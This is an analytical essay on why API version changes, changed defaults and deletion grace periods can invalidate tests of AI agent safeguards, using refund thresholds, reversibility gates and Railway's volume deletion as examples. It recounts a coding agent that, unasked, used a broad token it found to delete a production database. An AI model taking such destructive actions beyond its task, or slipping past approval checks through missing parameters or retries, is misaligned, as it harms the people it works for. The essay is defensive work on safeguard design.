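# API versions, deprecation headers and sunset policies as triggers for retesting agent safeguards

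## What a safeguard test assumes about an API

An application programming interface (API) is a set of operations that one organisation's software carries out at the request of other programs. A shop's website, for instance, uses a payments company's API to charge a customer's card. AI agents use the same interfaces. An agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a task for someone and chooses its own steps. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent's tools as external functions or APIs that it can use to gather information or take action. Those actions include refunding payments, deleting files and sending emails, so the teams that deploy agents put safeguards between the model and the API, and test them before relying on them. The tests reflect the API as it was when they were run. The company that runs the API keeps changing it, and some changes invalidate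 old test results even though the safeguard is the same.

### The parts of a request

The organisation that runs an API is the provider, and the program that sends requests to it is the client. The sample request in *Create a refund*, from the documentation of the payments company Stripe, shows the main parts of a request in four lines. The client sends the request to an endpoint, the web address of one operation, which here is creating refunds. It includes a secret key, a type of access token, which is a string of characters that identifies the caller's account and determines what the caller may do. It also includes a header, a labelled line sent with a request or response but separate from its main content, as defined by HTTP, the protocol that carries web traffic. This header gives the dated version of the API that the client wants. The last line holds a parameter, a named value that the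 client supplies, which identifies the charge to refund.

The provider replies with a status code (200 for success, 400 for a request it cannot accept) and a record of the refund that includes its identifier, amount, currency and status.

Stripe's sample request omits `amount`, which the documentation lists as an optional whole number. When a client leaves out an optional parameter, the provider applies a default value or behaviour. A schema lists each parameter's name, its type and whether it is required, in a form that software can check automatically.

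A language model cannot send an API request by itself. Developers give it a tool definition with a name, a description and a schema for the inputs. The model can then produce a tool call with the tool's name and a value for each parameter it fills in. Ordinary software around the model reads the call and sends the request to the API.

### Forms of safeguard

A safeguard is a rule, classifier, limit or approval step that decides whether an agent's action may go ahead. It usually checks the tool call before any request goes to the API provider.

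The simplest safeguards are lists of what an agent may and may not do. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, can write deny, ask and allow rules, which Claude Code applies in that order. It follows the first rule that matches, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. Other safeguards require a person's approval. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a software kit in which developers can mark a tool as needing approval. A call to that tool then pauses the run until someone approves or rejects the call. OpenAI advises developers to put checks next to the tool that causes the side effect, since checks on an agent's input run only for the first agent in a chain.

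Other safeguards sort actions by whether anyone can undo them. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) defines five classes: R0 has no outside effect, R1 allows exact restoration, R2 allows compensation at a bounded cost, R3 needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort to put right, and R4 is irreversible. Its gate asks for approval for actions in R2 or above. The gate in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a hand-written table of which tool undoes which to search for a sequence of calls that would undo the proposed action. It scores each step between 0 and 1, takes the lowest score as the sequence's score, and refuses the action if it finds no sequence or the score is below 0.80. On simulated airline, retail and telecoms tasks, the gate raised the mean task reward in eight of eighteen combinations of model and domain, but Kang and colleagues caution that reward does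 not directly measure prevented harm.

A spending limit caps how much an agent may commit without asking. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a pre-approved budget as an alternative to a prompt for R2 actions, but they replayed recorded agent runs without one, so they did not test how well budgets work. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes standing approvals, in which a reviewer approves a pattern of operation once and later operations that match it proceed without a prompt. It considers them useful for routine work, though they move human judgement away from the individual action.

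### A refund rule and its five assumptions

Suppose a shop has an agent that answers complaints and issues refunds through a payments provider's API, and a person must approve any refund above 500 dollars. Rules like this are common. OpenAI's practical guide gives authorising large refunds as an example of an action that calls for human oversight, and the sample code in *Tool Approvals*, part of Vercel's documentation for a kit for building agents, holds back any payment above 1,000.

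The provider counts in cents, so the rule compares `amount` with 50,000. To test it, the team feeds it tool calls for refunds of 20, 499, 501 and 4,000 dollars, with recorded responses standing in for the API so that no money moves. The last two stop for approval and the others go through. One more case returns an error, and the team confirms that the agent tries again. The rule passes. That pass is worth something for as long as these statements hold:

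- The amount field means what it meant on the day of the test.
- A request without an amount does what it did then, whether that was a full refund, a partial one or an error.
- Someone can still cancel a refund that went out by mistake.
- The agent's token reaches the shop's own account and no other.
- An error means that nothing happened.

The test assumes that the API counts amounts in the smallest unit of a currency, as Stripe does and as Primer's *Refund a payment* does, where 7 dollars is 700. If the invented provider moves to whole dollars, the agent will read the new tool definition and send 4000 for a 4,000-dollar refund. The rule compares 4000 with 50,000 and lets the refund through. The old test still passes, because it sends 400,000 for the same refund and stops at the prompt. Running the test against the live API would probably expose the problem, because the 499-dollar case would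 request 49,900 dollars.

Renaming the field can do similar damage if the agent starts using the new name while the rule still reads the old one. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reimbursement agent whose API replaces a `retention_days` field with a differently named policy setting. One user's agent may hit a missing-key error and stop. Another, which has stored a procedure written for the old field, may generate invalid requests and apply obsolete retention rules in later compliance checks. This is an untested illustration from a position paper, but it shows why a visible API error does not guarantee that the agent fails safely.

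Providers differ on how they handle a refund request that omits the amount. Stripe refunds the whole payment, according to *Refund and cancel payments*. Primer refunds whatever remains after earlier refunds, and Coinify's *Create Refund* describes the same behaviour. Under Wix's *Create Refund*, a missing amount means the full charge, and the request fails if part of the payment has already been refunded. Wix labels that API a developer preview, subject to change.

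Suppose the invented provider required an amount when the team ran its test, and later makes it optional with a full refund as the default. Existing clients all send an amount, so their code keeps working and this is not a breaking change, meaning one that can make correct client code fail. It is still safety-relevant, because it alters what harm an action can do. If the agent requests a refund on a 4,000-dollar order without giving an amount, the rule compares a missing value with 50,000. In JavaScript that comparison is false, so the refund goes through without a prompt. The test would pass even if the team reran it against the live API, because every test call includes an amount.

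Vercel's sample avoids the problem by making the amount a required field in the tool's schema. Regenerating that schema from the provider's would remove the protection. Anthropic documents the same gap in Claude Code, where a rule on a parameter never matches a call that omits the parameter. These rules also compare the literal input, so a rule written for a model's short alias doesn't match the model's full identifier.

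**Cancellation.** The shop accepts unsupervised refunds below its 500-dollar line partly because an employee can review the day's refunds and cancel the wrong ones. In practice, the employee may have little chance to do so. Stripe lets users cancel some card refunds for a short period, but only through its web dashboard, so an agent with only an API key could not cancel its own mistake. Stripe does not allow cancellation once the refund has been processed as a reversal of the original charge. If the invented provider starts paying refunds out instantly, the safeguard will still stop or pass the same test calls, but the shop will lose the money from each mistaken refund below the line.

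Reversibility classifiers build this assumption into their tables. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that revise their work as they go, treats a task's reversibility ratio as a structural property, determined by the task's tool configuration and known before execution begins. Experiments by Waghmare and Sufi suggest that a tool's name, at least, does not fully determine whether its actions can be undone. The documented way of undoing a commit in Git, a version-control program, restored everything they measured in ordinary cases, but lost the record of a pending merge in both cases where there was one. Reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain form field in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tried, but not in Safari. They warn that their own records can become outdated when tools or deployments change.

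**The token.** The rule checks only the size of a refund. Whose money pays for it depends on the token and on how the provider arranges its accounts. On Stripe Connect, which serves platforms that take payments for other businesses, Stripe debits refunds from either the business or the platform, depending on how the platform set up the original charge. If the shop's owner buys a second shop and the provider merges the two accounts under the existing token, the agent could refund 450 dollars to a customer of the second shop from a balance it was never meant to touch. The test would still pass because it used orders from the first shop. Stripe recommends restricted keys with only the permissions a client needs, which is sound advice, but the provider still defines what each permission covers.

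A refund can also do harm unrelated to its size. If the client gives `fraudulent` as the reason, Stripe adds the customer's card and email address to the merchant's block lists. If a provider added an effect like this to an existing value, every result in the shop's test would stay the same.

Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to treat a request that returns status code 500 as indeterminate, because the operation may have had effects despite the error. A connection can also drop after the provider has acted but before the client receives the response. To avoid repeating an operation when they retry, clients send an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the provider recognise the repeated request and return the first result. In version 1 of its API, Stripe keeps these keys for at least 24 hours and may then delete them, after which reusing a key can trigger a new operation.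 Version 2 has a 30-day window and replays responses differently.

The invented provider might switch from checking each refund before replying to processing refunds in the background and returning an error whenever the work runs slow. If the agent requests a $400 refund on a $900 order, receives an error, and retries with a new key, the customer could get $800 through two calls that are each below the threshold. The shop's recorded test, in which the agent meets an error and tries again, would still pass. Stripe rejects refunds that total more than the original charge, but that cap would not stop $800 in refunds on a $900 order. Repeated partial refunds could also defeat the rule without any error, so the shop would do well to add a limit per order or per day that counts calls that returned errors.

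### Retests by event and by calendar

Revalidation, or retesting, means rerunning the tests that justify trust in a safeguard after something they assumed may have changed. If the shop only replayed recorded responses, its test would still pass even if the API had changed. A useful retest has to call the provider's current API, preferably in a test environment, and check the assumptions as well as the rule. For the shop, that means sending a refund with no amount, cancelling a refund, and trying the token on an order from another account.

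A trigger is an event or date that causes a team to schedule a retest. Some security regimes require both kinds. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls*, companies that separate payment-card data from the rest of their networks must run penetration tests on that separation at least every six months, and again after any change to the method of separation. US federal guidance on the continuing authorisation of information systems also distinguishes time-driven from event-driven assessment, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government contracting.

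A calendar retest can catch an unannounced change, but it may come late. If the default for a missing amount changes the day after a quarterly retest, the shop is exposed for three months. An event-triggered retest can take place before the change reaches the agent, and it takes no work while the API is unchanged, but it depends on the team learning of the event. That is easy under the payment-card rule, because the company making the change must also test it. The shop's provider is a separate company with many clients. It doesn't know about the 500-dollar rule and may see little reason to draw attention to a change that breaks nobody's code.

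Research on agents gives limited guidance on when to retest safeguards. Qian and colleagues observe that existing tool benchmarks test agents against fixed APIs, and they argue that safety checks have to run again after an agent adapts to an update. They also cite a study of 998 bug reports from agent frameworks in which API misuse and incompatibility made up over half of the failures. The study covers only failures that somebody noticed and reported. An unprompted 4,000-dollar refund could go unreported because the software on both sides would record it as a success.

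Providers publish a good deal about their changes in dated versions, version numbers, HTTP headers and changelogs. The shop, like any team in its position, needs to know which of these signals would show that one of the five assumptions no longer holds, and whether the signal would arrive before the refund goes out.

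## Breaking changes and changes in the harm an action can do

Most of the signals that providers publish depend on whether they judge a change to be breaking. If a provider thinks a change could make correct client code fail, it issues a new version or warns its customers. Otherwise it usually makes the change for everyone at once. The shop with the refund rule is concerned with what happens to its money, and a provider can correctly judge whether a change is breaking without considering that.

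### What providers count as compatible

Providers mostly define breaking changes by listing the changes that they don't count as breaking. In 2022, Stripe's list in *API upgrades* covered new resources, new optional request parameters, new response fields, a different order of fields, and changes to the length or format of opaque strings such as identifiers. Stripe issued a new dated version only for backward-incompatible changes, so customers got the listed changes without choosing them. The current upgrade page, *Upgrade your integration*, has no such list, and Stripe's *Changelog* labels each entry as breaking or non-breaking instead. In *Versioning*, Stripe gives customers an assurance about their code, that they can "safely upgrade to any monthly release without updating your code".

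Increase, whose financial API has no version numbers, publishes a list of compatible changes much like Stripe's, and it includes changes to the wording of error messages. In *API changes* (2025), the payments company Checkout.com counts changes to the format of identifiers as compatible, even the removal of their prefixes. In *API Versioning and Deprecation Notices*, the US non-profit Opportunity@Work also treats as compatible any change to the number of items in one listing or to its rate limits, which cap how many requests a client may send in a given time.

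Ordinary client code keeps working after all of these changes, but a safeguard may not. Suppose the shop caps its daily refunds by fetching the day's list from the provider and adding up the amounts. If the provider cuts the list from 100 items per request to 50, and the shop's code reads only the first batch, the cap will miss half the refunds on a day with 100. The provider could fairly blame the shop's code for not fetching every batch. It could also fault a rule that picks out wholesale accounts by the prefix of their identifiers, since providers tell clients not to read meaning into identifiers. But a change to a rate limit can increase the risk even when the shop's code is correct, because the limit bounds the damage a runaway agent can do in an hour. If the provider doubles the limit, the possible damage doubles and no client program fails.

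GitHub instead lists the changes to its REST API that it counts as breaking. These include removing or renaming a parameter, making an optional parameter required, and changing what authentication or permission a request needs. The permissions rule protects clients from losing access, but it doesn't cover a token that gains access to something new, because GitHub treats a new endpoint as a non-breaking addition.

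AIP-180, Google's rules for designers of its own APIs, goes further than any of these. It requires compatibility of source (old code still compiles against the new library), wire format (old and new programs can still exchange messages) and semantics (an old request still does what a reasonable developer would expect). It treats a change to a default value as breaking, as well as any change in visible behaviour that is likely to break reasonable user code, even if Google never documented that behaviour.

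Whether a change breaks code can also depend on the client's programming language. *Breaking changes in JSON APIs*, a post that draws on work with Stripe's API, discusses making a required parameter optional, the kind of change that let a refund request with no amount past the approval rule in the shop's case. In a language such as Java, which checks types before a program runs, the provider's client library would have to give the parameter a new type, and upgrading the library would stop customers' programs from compiling. Stripe builds its libraries for these languages in a way that avoids this error, which saves developers some work but also removes the only warning a Java shop would have had.

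A safety-relevant change alters what harm an action can do, whom it affects, or whether anyone can undo it. Only AIP-180 comes close to covering such changes, and only when they break users' code. In spring 2026, a hosting company made such a change to a single API call. The public record of what it changed and when it told people is unusually good.

### How Railway changed what a deletion does

Railway hosts applications and databases, and its customers keep their data on volumes, which are virtual disks attached to a running service. Until August 2025, deleting a volume was final. Railway had introduced a grace period for whole projects that March, in *Project Deletion Grace Period, Railpack Improvements* (2025), and in August its *Changelog #0252* (2025) announced that customers could restore a deleted volume with one click within 48 hours. The entry did not distinguish between deletions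 through the web dashboard and deletions through the API, but only dashboard deletions had the grace period. A call to `volumeDelete`, the API operation for deleting a volume, still erased it at once.

A safeguard team that read the August entry would have had good reason to move `volumeDelete` from its irreversible list to its reversible one, and perhaps to drop the approval step, but the new classification would have been wrong for eight months.

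*How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, includes simplified server code in which one function can delete a volume immediately or after a delay. The function deletes the volume immediately if its `delayDeletion` flag is false, or if it receives no user or no patch (the batch of staged changes that a dashboard user commits). Otherwise it records a future deletion date, emails the administrators and waits. A client that calls `volumeDelete` supplies only the volume's identifier, so it can neither set nor see the flag.

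On 13 April 2026 a customer with two conflicting volumes deleted the wrong one through the API and lost a production database. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked Railway whether any copy survived. An employee replied that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard, and that the API documentation warned of permanent deletion.

Later that month it happened to PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses, and this time an AI agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude, made the API call. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account. The agent was working on something unrelated and decided that deleting a volume was a reasonable step, although nobody had asked it to delete a database. It found an API token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the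 account, and used it to call `volumeDelete` on the production volume.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed Railway more than the agent. Tom's Hardware reported that he complained that Railway's API allowed destructive actions without confirmation and that wiping a volume also deleted its backups. Railway held separate disaster backups, and Crane announced on 27 April that it had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

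Railway then changed the API to behave like the dashboard. Abdelwahab's post, online by 29 April, described the change as already made. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), changelog entry 0288, followed on 1 May. Warning time is the time from when a team can read a signal to when the change takes effect. For a team that relied on the changelog, it was minus two days at best.

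The changelog entry was also the only such signal, and it mentions no new API version. The operation kept its name, still took a volume identifier, and still returned true or false, so comparing the schema before and after would have shown no change in the call itself. Comparing the documentation would have shown no change either. In April, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* said that the call "will permanently delete the volume and all its data", and that sentence was still there on 11 August, more than three months after the change.

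The tool that an agent sees can also stay the same. Glama, a directory of tool servers for AI agents, hosts the code of a third-party server that wraps the same operation. When Railway replies with true, that server returns "Volume deleted successfully" to the agent. The message was accurate in early April, but by May the volume would still exist for two more days.

### Checks written for the old behaviour

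Although the new behaviour is safer, support threads from the following summer suggest that a safeguard team could not safely have ignored it. A natural way to check a deletion is to request it, list the volumes, and treat the deletion as failed if the volume is still there, but this check stopped being reliable in late April.

In August, meirelon reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that Railway's API and command-line tool both confirmed a deletion that never happened. meirelon had tried five ways of deleting the volume, including attaching it to a new service and deleting that service, but it was still listed each time. Railway replied that the first deletion had worked and that the volume was in its 48-hour window. meirelon accepted this and pointed out that a reply such as "queued for deletion" would have ended the investigation at the first attempt.

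alfer-svg (2026), in *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, made the same mistake in the same month, tried six routes, and finally asked staff to remove the volume by hand. The request included a plea not to touch another volume. The one to be deleted was `postgres-volume-R-MM`, and the live production database in the same project was on `postgres-volume`. An agent that treated the listing as proof of failure and kept trying broader methods, as both of these people did, could easily end up deleting the wrong one.

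A monitor that checks after each agent session whether the production database still exists can also miss a pending deletion. In *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, egartei5 had accidentally deleted a database service, recreated it and reattached the volume. The database and the website were online again, so the monitor would have raised no alarm that day. But Railway confirmed that it would still erase the volume on 12 August unless an administrator cancelled the deletion.

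Railway's listing includes the deletion date that a corrected check needs. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026) quotes an entry that shows the volume as ready and attached to a service, with its deletion date on another line. A check that reads only the status will miss the deletion, but one that also reads the date will catch it up to two days before the data disappears. The volume is frozen in the meantime. The customer who posted the thread could not browse it or properly detach it, and lost the data, which was only development data.

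To undo a deletion, an administrator has to use a link that Railway sends by email. Abdelwahab describes instant undo as now available in the API, but Railway's replies to meirelon, to egartei5 and to the customer with the frozen volume mention only the link. In Waghmare and Sufi's five classes, the change moved `volumeDelete` from R4 (irreversible) to something like R3 (recovery needs a person or an outside process), though a deletion becomes R4 again after 48 hours. A gate that treated the call as freely reversible would be wrong again, since an agent with only a token could not undo its own deletion.

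The delay also has a drawback. Railway told alfer-svg that nobody can shorten the window. If a company must erase leaked personal data immediately, the call that used to do so now takes two days, and a rule that counts the erasure as complete when the API returns true is wrong until then.

### Four kinds of change

Roboflow, which hosts image datasets and models for computer vision, made a similar change in May 2026. It stopped erasing projects, dataset versions and workflows as soon as a user deleted them. According to Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* (2026), they now go to a trash folder for 30 days, and users can delete and restore them through the dashboard, the API, the Python library or the command line. Deleting a project also cancels any training job running on it, and the notice describes how to restore the project but doesn't mention the job. Users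 can also empty the trash immediately, so permanent deletion is now a separate operation. A rule that requires approval before a delete now interrupts the agent at a step that someone can undo. If the agent can also empty the trash, the rule needs to cover that operation too.

In October 2020, a change to Google Drive made moving a file to the trash more dangerous, though the agent's requests and Google's replies stayed the same. Trashed files used to stay in Drive until somebody emptied the trash, but Google now deletes them after 30 days. This weakens a safeguard that lets an agent move files to the trash but never delete them, on the ground that a person can always get them back. Before the change, a quarterly review of the agent's work was frequent enough to catch a wrongly trashed file, but now the file may be gone by the time of the review.

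Railway's change shows that the same event can break one client and not another. A volume in its grace period still counts towards the customer's storage. *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* describes how a customer on Railway's free plan deleted a service and then could not deploy its replacement, because the old volume was taking up the allowance. ddsna had hit the ten-volume limit in the same way about a year earlier, when only the dashboard had a grace period. Once the API had one too, a working script that deletes a volume and immediately creates another could start to fail for a customer near the limit.

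| | The harm an action can do stays the same | The harm an action can do changes |
|---|---|---|
| Existing code keeps working | Stripe adds Wero, a bank payment method | Roboflow moves deleted projects to a 30-day trash; Google Drive begins to delete trashed files after 30 days |
| Existing code can fail | Stripe removes the field `currencies_supported` from account records | Railway delays deletion by 48 hours, for a customer near the storage limit |

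Changes in the left-hand column may not belong there for every team. Stripe's changelog labels the addition of Wero as non-breaking, and it changes nothing for a shop that doesn't offer Wero. A shop that does would have to check how Wero refunds behave before trusting its old refund tests. Removing `currencies_supported` breaks any program that reads it but moves no money, unless a safeguard used the field to decide which currencies an agent may pay out. Providers can say which row a change belongs to, at least for most clients, but the column depends on what the agent does and what the safeguard assumes, which only the team that runs them knows.

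### Does an unchanged version show that a safeguard still holds?

The cases above support a short argument:

1. Providers' compatibility promises protect working code.
2. Safeguards depend on the consequences of an action.
3. Some changes alter the consequences and leave the code working.
4. So an unchanged version does not show that a safeguard still holds.

The premise about promises holds for most of the lists but only partly for AIP-180. Reasonable code might delete a volume and then confirm that it is gone, so a provider that followed AIP-180 strictly would probably have had to treat Railway's change as breaking. It would also have to announce a change to the default for refund requests without an amount, for example from the whole payment to whatever remains of it. But under AIP-180, compatibility depends on what clients already do successfully, so the shop's provider could still make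 a required amount optional without notice.

Providers generally protect undocumented behaviour less than this. Increase tells customers that it sometimes moves a response field, keeps returning it in the old place as well, and removes the old place from its reference. A safeguard that reads the old place still works, but it now depends on undocumented behaviour. Documentation can also stay the same when behaviour changes, as Railway's sentence about permanent deletion did.

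Some safeguards are exceptions to the premise because they don't depend on how much harm an action can do. A flat ban on `volumeDelete` worked equally well before and after April, because it stops the call whatever the call does. A check that a tool call contains all its required fields doesn't depend on the harm either. The premise holds for safeguards that let some actions through because the harm is small or can be undone. These include the approval threshold on refunds, spending limits, the reversibility gates of Waghmare and Sufi and of Kang and colleagues, and any allow list. The ban also involves a judgement about harm, since somebody decided which calls were bad enough to ban. If a call that isn't on the list becomes more harmful, the ban will still pass its tests, but the list will be incomplete.

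The Railway, Roboflow and Google Drive examples show that some changes alter an action's consequences while code keeps working, but not how common such changes are. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026), Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy audited 11 official changelog items from Stripe and the note-taking service Notion, dated between 2022 and 2026. They matched six to edits of documentation or parameters and three to additions or mergers of neighbouring tools, and set aside two as larger restructurings. They wanted to check whether their artificial changes resembled real ones, and 11 items would be too few to estimate frequency anyway. None of their categories covers changes in what an action does.

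One genuine case is enough to support the conclusion, and Railway's is one. The conclusion is limited, though, because an unchanged version still makes some changes unlikely, such as a renamed field. It is therefore evidence that some of a test's assumptions still hold.

Another reason to expect changes in consequences without a new version is that a provider trying to prevent harm has a strong motive to apply its change to everyone at once, as Railway did. If Railway had offered the 48-hour window only in a new version of its API and left existing clients on the old one until they chose to move, as Stripe does with breaking changes, any agent that found an old token could have kept deleting databases instantly through the old version. Teams that pin a version should therefore expect safety changes to reach them anyway, including changes that break their checks. Providers may be as quick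 to shorten an undo period to save on storage or comply with a law, and those changes put the team at greater risk.

### Does a breaking change fail safely?

Breaking changes matter to a safeguard team because an agent can respond to an error by trying something else, and the tool definition that tells it how to use the API may itself have changed. If the client were an ordinary program, a breaking change would make its requests fail, and a failed request doesn't refund or delete anything. The team could then mostly leave breaking changes to the engineers who keep the client running, and spend its time on changes that don't break the code.

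Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured the first half of this. They gave models tasks that required a tool call and compared the call with the correct one, before and after changing how the tool was presented. They put outdated examples in the description, renamed parameters, and added extra tools with overlapping descriptions. They did not change what any tool did. They mainly tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 300 tasks from DICE-BENCH, a set of conversations between several people, and 200 from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

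An automatic check against the schema would have caught most of the new failures. On DICE-BENCH, the model got 22 tasks right before the alterations and wrong afterwards. In 20 of them, the faulty call was invalid or incomplete, and in the other two it was well-formed but had a wrong value. On the Berkeley tasks, all 45 new failures came from invalid or incomplete calls.

The proportion is less comforting if it includes the tasks that the model also got wrong at the start. Of the 169 wrong calls under the altered definitions, 33, or about one in five, passed the schema check. Some of these errors may be trivial, because the scoring compared text strictly and counted "Office" and "the office" as different answers. But the shop's 4,000-dollar refund would also have passed, because a call with the amount 4000 was still valid after the invented provider switched from cents to whole dollars.

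The alterations also differed in how much they lowered accuracy. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues applied them one at a time on DICE-BENCH, outdated examples lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, renamed parameters by 0.7 and a single extra tool by 4.7. All three together lowered it by 5.0 points. These differences come from one small model and 300 tasks, and GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, had a smaller drop even with several alterations at once, from 86.5 to 84.0 per cent on the Berkeley tasks. Still, the result does not fit well with the providers' lists. Renaming a parameter is a standard example of a breaking change, while Increase lists a new resource as a compatible change. If a team generates its agent's tools from the provider's API, a new resource becomes an extra tool.

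The paper's proposed remedy also matters for safety. When a call fails the schema check, the system shows the model the errors and asks for a corrected call. This raised accuracy from 71.7 to 81.3 per cent on DICE-BENCH and from 58.0 to 80.5 per cent on the Berkeley tasks, while asking again without showing the errors achieved 72.7 and 61.0. Repair is useful to a team that wants its agent to keep working, but it also means the agent no longer stops when the interface changes. If the provider renamed `amount` and made refunds final in the same release, the error about the missing field might have been the shop's only warning, and the agent would correct the call and send the refund within seconds. The experiment could not have detected such a case, because the tools' behaviour never changed. Chattopadhyay and colleagues do warn that repair could mask a malicious tool added to the list, and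 they recommend checking where new tools come from.

The experiment also doesn't show whether an agent notices a plausible wrong value as often as an explicit error, because it ends with the tool call, before any API has replied. A proper comparison would give agents the same task against two changed APIs, one that returned an error and one that accepted the request but did something different, and count how often they stopped or asked for help. The closest evidence in the Railway case is the August threads, which concern people rather than agents. meirelon and alfer-svg both noticed that the reply and the listing disagreed, but they concluded that the deletion had failed, and neither guessed that the API now did something else.

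Abdelwahab believes that a person who realises they have made a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse, but he gives no figures. Qian and colleagues describe a reimbursement agent that applies obsolete rules after a field changes, but the example is hypothetical. Both describe ways a visible error can lead to a harmful action, though neither is strong evidence of how often this happens.

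Errors can also occur halfway through a task. For example, a script might replace a volume by deleting the old one and then creating a new one. If the customer is near the storage limit, under Railway's new behaviour the deletion succeeds but the creation fails. The service then has no disk, the old data will be erased in 48 hours, and anyone reading the error message learns only that the account has exceeded its resources.

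## Dated API versions and what pinning one holds still

Many providers name each version of their API by date and let a client pin one by naming it explicitly. The client then keeps that version's behaviour until its developers decide to move, so they choose when to take breaking changes. A safeguard team can use a pin to keep part of the API as it was on the day of a test, and can treat the release of a newer version as a reason to schedule a retest. In both cases the team has to know which version a request actually runs under, which is easy to get wrong.

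### How Stripe assigns a version to a request

Stripe API versions have names such as `2026-09-30.endive`, which combine a date with a major release. Versions older than `2024-09-30.acacia` have only a date. Since Acacia, Stripe has published a version every month and a major release twice a year, naming the major releases after plants in alphabetical order. Stripe explained when it opened the Dahlia release with `2026-03-25.dahlia` that the first version of a major release contains breaking changes and later versions in that release make only additive changes. A shop on that version could move to `2026-08-26.dahlia` without changing its code, but might have to change it for Endive.

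Stripe settles the version of each request as follows:

1. If the request carries a `Stripe-Version` header, Stripe uses the version named there, for that request only.
2. If the developers set no version but use a recent release of one of Stripe's client libraries, the library asks for the version that was current when Stripe released it. In Java, Go and .NET, developers cannot choose another.
3. If the request names no version at all, Stripe uses the account's default. The default dates from the account's first API request and stays the same until someone upgrades it in Workbench, Stripe's dashboard for developers.

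Stripe returns each response in the same version as the request. It advises developers to specify the version in their code so that a change in the dashboard can't alter how a program behaves. It requires a version header on requests made with a key that covers a whole organisation.

Under these rules a single shop can use several versions at once. If the agent's software is in Python and the safeguard is in Java, each uses the API version tied to the release date of its own library. Webhooks, the messages that Stripe sends to a client's server when something happens, have their own version, which the client can set only when it creates the endpoint that receives them. A safeguard that adds up the day's refunds from webhooks may therefore read records in a different version from the agent's.

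Developers may not notice that their requests run under different API versions. In *6.10*, an entry in the issue tracker for CiviCRM, a program charities use to manage their donors, a user quoted a promise in the release notes that the software would force Stripe's version `2023-08-16`. Most requests did use it, but requests to create payment methods still ran under the account's default, `2020-08-27`. The user saw no harm from this. Stripe's Workbench lists the versions an account's recent requests used, so a safeguard team can check there before relying on a pinned version.

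A test environment can also use a different API version from the live one. Stripe's sandboxes have their own default version. A sandbox that copies the live account's settings takes on that account's version, but a blank one starts on the latest. A team that tests its refund rule in a blank sandbox, without specifying a version in its requests, may be testing a version that its live agent won't use for years.

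When a platform calls Stripe's API for another business, it adds a `Stripe-Account` header to identify that business, according to Stripe's *Make API calls for connected accounts*. If the platform doesn't specify a version, Stripe uses the platform's default, not the business's, according to *API のアップグレード*, the Japanese edition of Stripe's upgrade guide. A shop whose refunds go through a platform's agent therefore can't pin the API version the agent uses. That version changes when the platform upgrades, and the shop may not be told.

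The same guide describes another case where pinning a version in the client's code has no effect. When Stripe itself performs a billing step, such as creating the invoice for a subscription's next period, it uses the account's default version because the client sends no request that could carry a version header.

### What happens when a version expires

Stripe's guides to versioning give no date when an old version stops working, and the CiviCRM user's default version was more than three years behind the newest. GitHub and Shopify, which runs software for online shops, both retire old versions, but they differ considerably in how they treat clients that don't move to a newer one.

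| | Stripe | GitHub | Shopify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the client names a version | `Stripe-Version` header | `X-GitHub-Api-Version` header | The web address of the request |
| New versions | Monthly, with breaking changes twice a year | When there are breaking changes | Every quarter |
| Client names no version | Account's default | Oldest supported version | Oldest supported version |
| Support | No end date given | At least 24 months after the next version | At least 12 months from release |
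| Client names an expired version | Does not arise | Error 410 | Oldest supported version, with no error |

GitHub began versioning its REST API in late 2022 and named the existing API `2022-11-28`, so existing clients did not need to change (*To infinity and beyond*, 2022). The next version was `2026-03-10`. GitHub will support `2022-11-28` until 10 March 2028 (*API Versions*). After that, a request that names it will fail with status code 410 (Gone) and change no data. A request that names no version will use the next oldest supported version, and GitHub warns that its behaviour may change.

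Shopify moves even clients that name a version to a newer one when theirs expires, without returning an error, and calls this falling forward. Version `2025-04` came out on 1 April 2025 and remained available until 16 April 2026. An app that kept requesting it after that date got `2025-07`, then `2025-10` from 16 July, and is scheduled to get `2026-01` from 16 October. An app whose pin has expired therefore moves to a new version every three months. Shopify introduced the rule so that apps written before it had versions would keep working. The rule is sensible for most apps, since a small change in a response does less damage than a shop's software stopping. For a safeguard, it means that the API can change while every request still succeeds.

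Shopify reveals the move in the `X-Shopify-API-Version` header, which gives the version it actually used and appears on every response and webhook. The best use of this header is to compare it with a stored record of the version under which the safeguard last passed its tests. If the two differ, the safeguard is running on an untested version, even if the client requested exactly what it received. Comparing the header with the requested version is simpler, but that check would raise an alarm on 16 April and every day after, so someone might well silence it before the next move in July.

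The header arrives with the response, so if the agent's first request after the move to a new version is a refund, the shop learns of the change only after the refund has gone out. The software around the agent can avoid this by making a harmless request first, such as reading the shop's name, and blocking risky calls if the header shows an untested version. This adds one request per session. The expiry dates are also public about a year ahead, so a team that keeps them in a calendar should need the header only as a backup.

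GitHub's error seems safer than Shopify's lack of one, but an agent that writes its own requests may undo the advantage. After receiving a 410, it may retry without the version header, and GitHub will then serve the next version. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that models often repair a faulty call when they see the error message, though nobody seems to have tested this repair. To prevent it, the software that sends the request should add the header itself, where the model can't change it.

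### What stays the same under a pin

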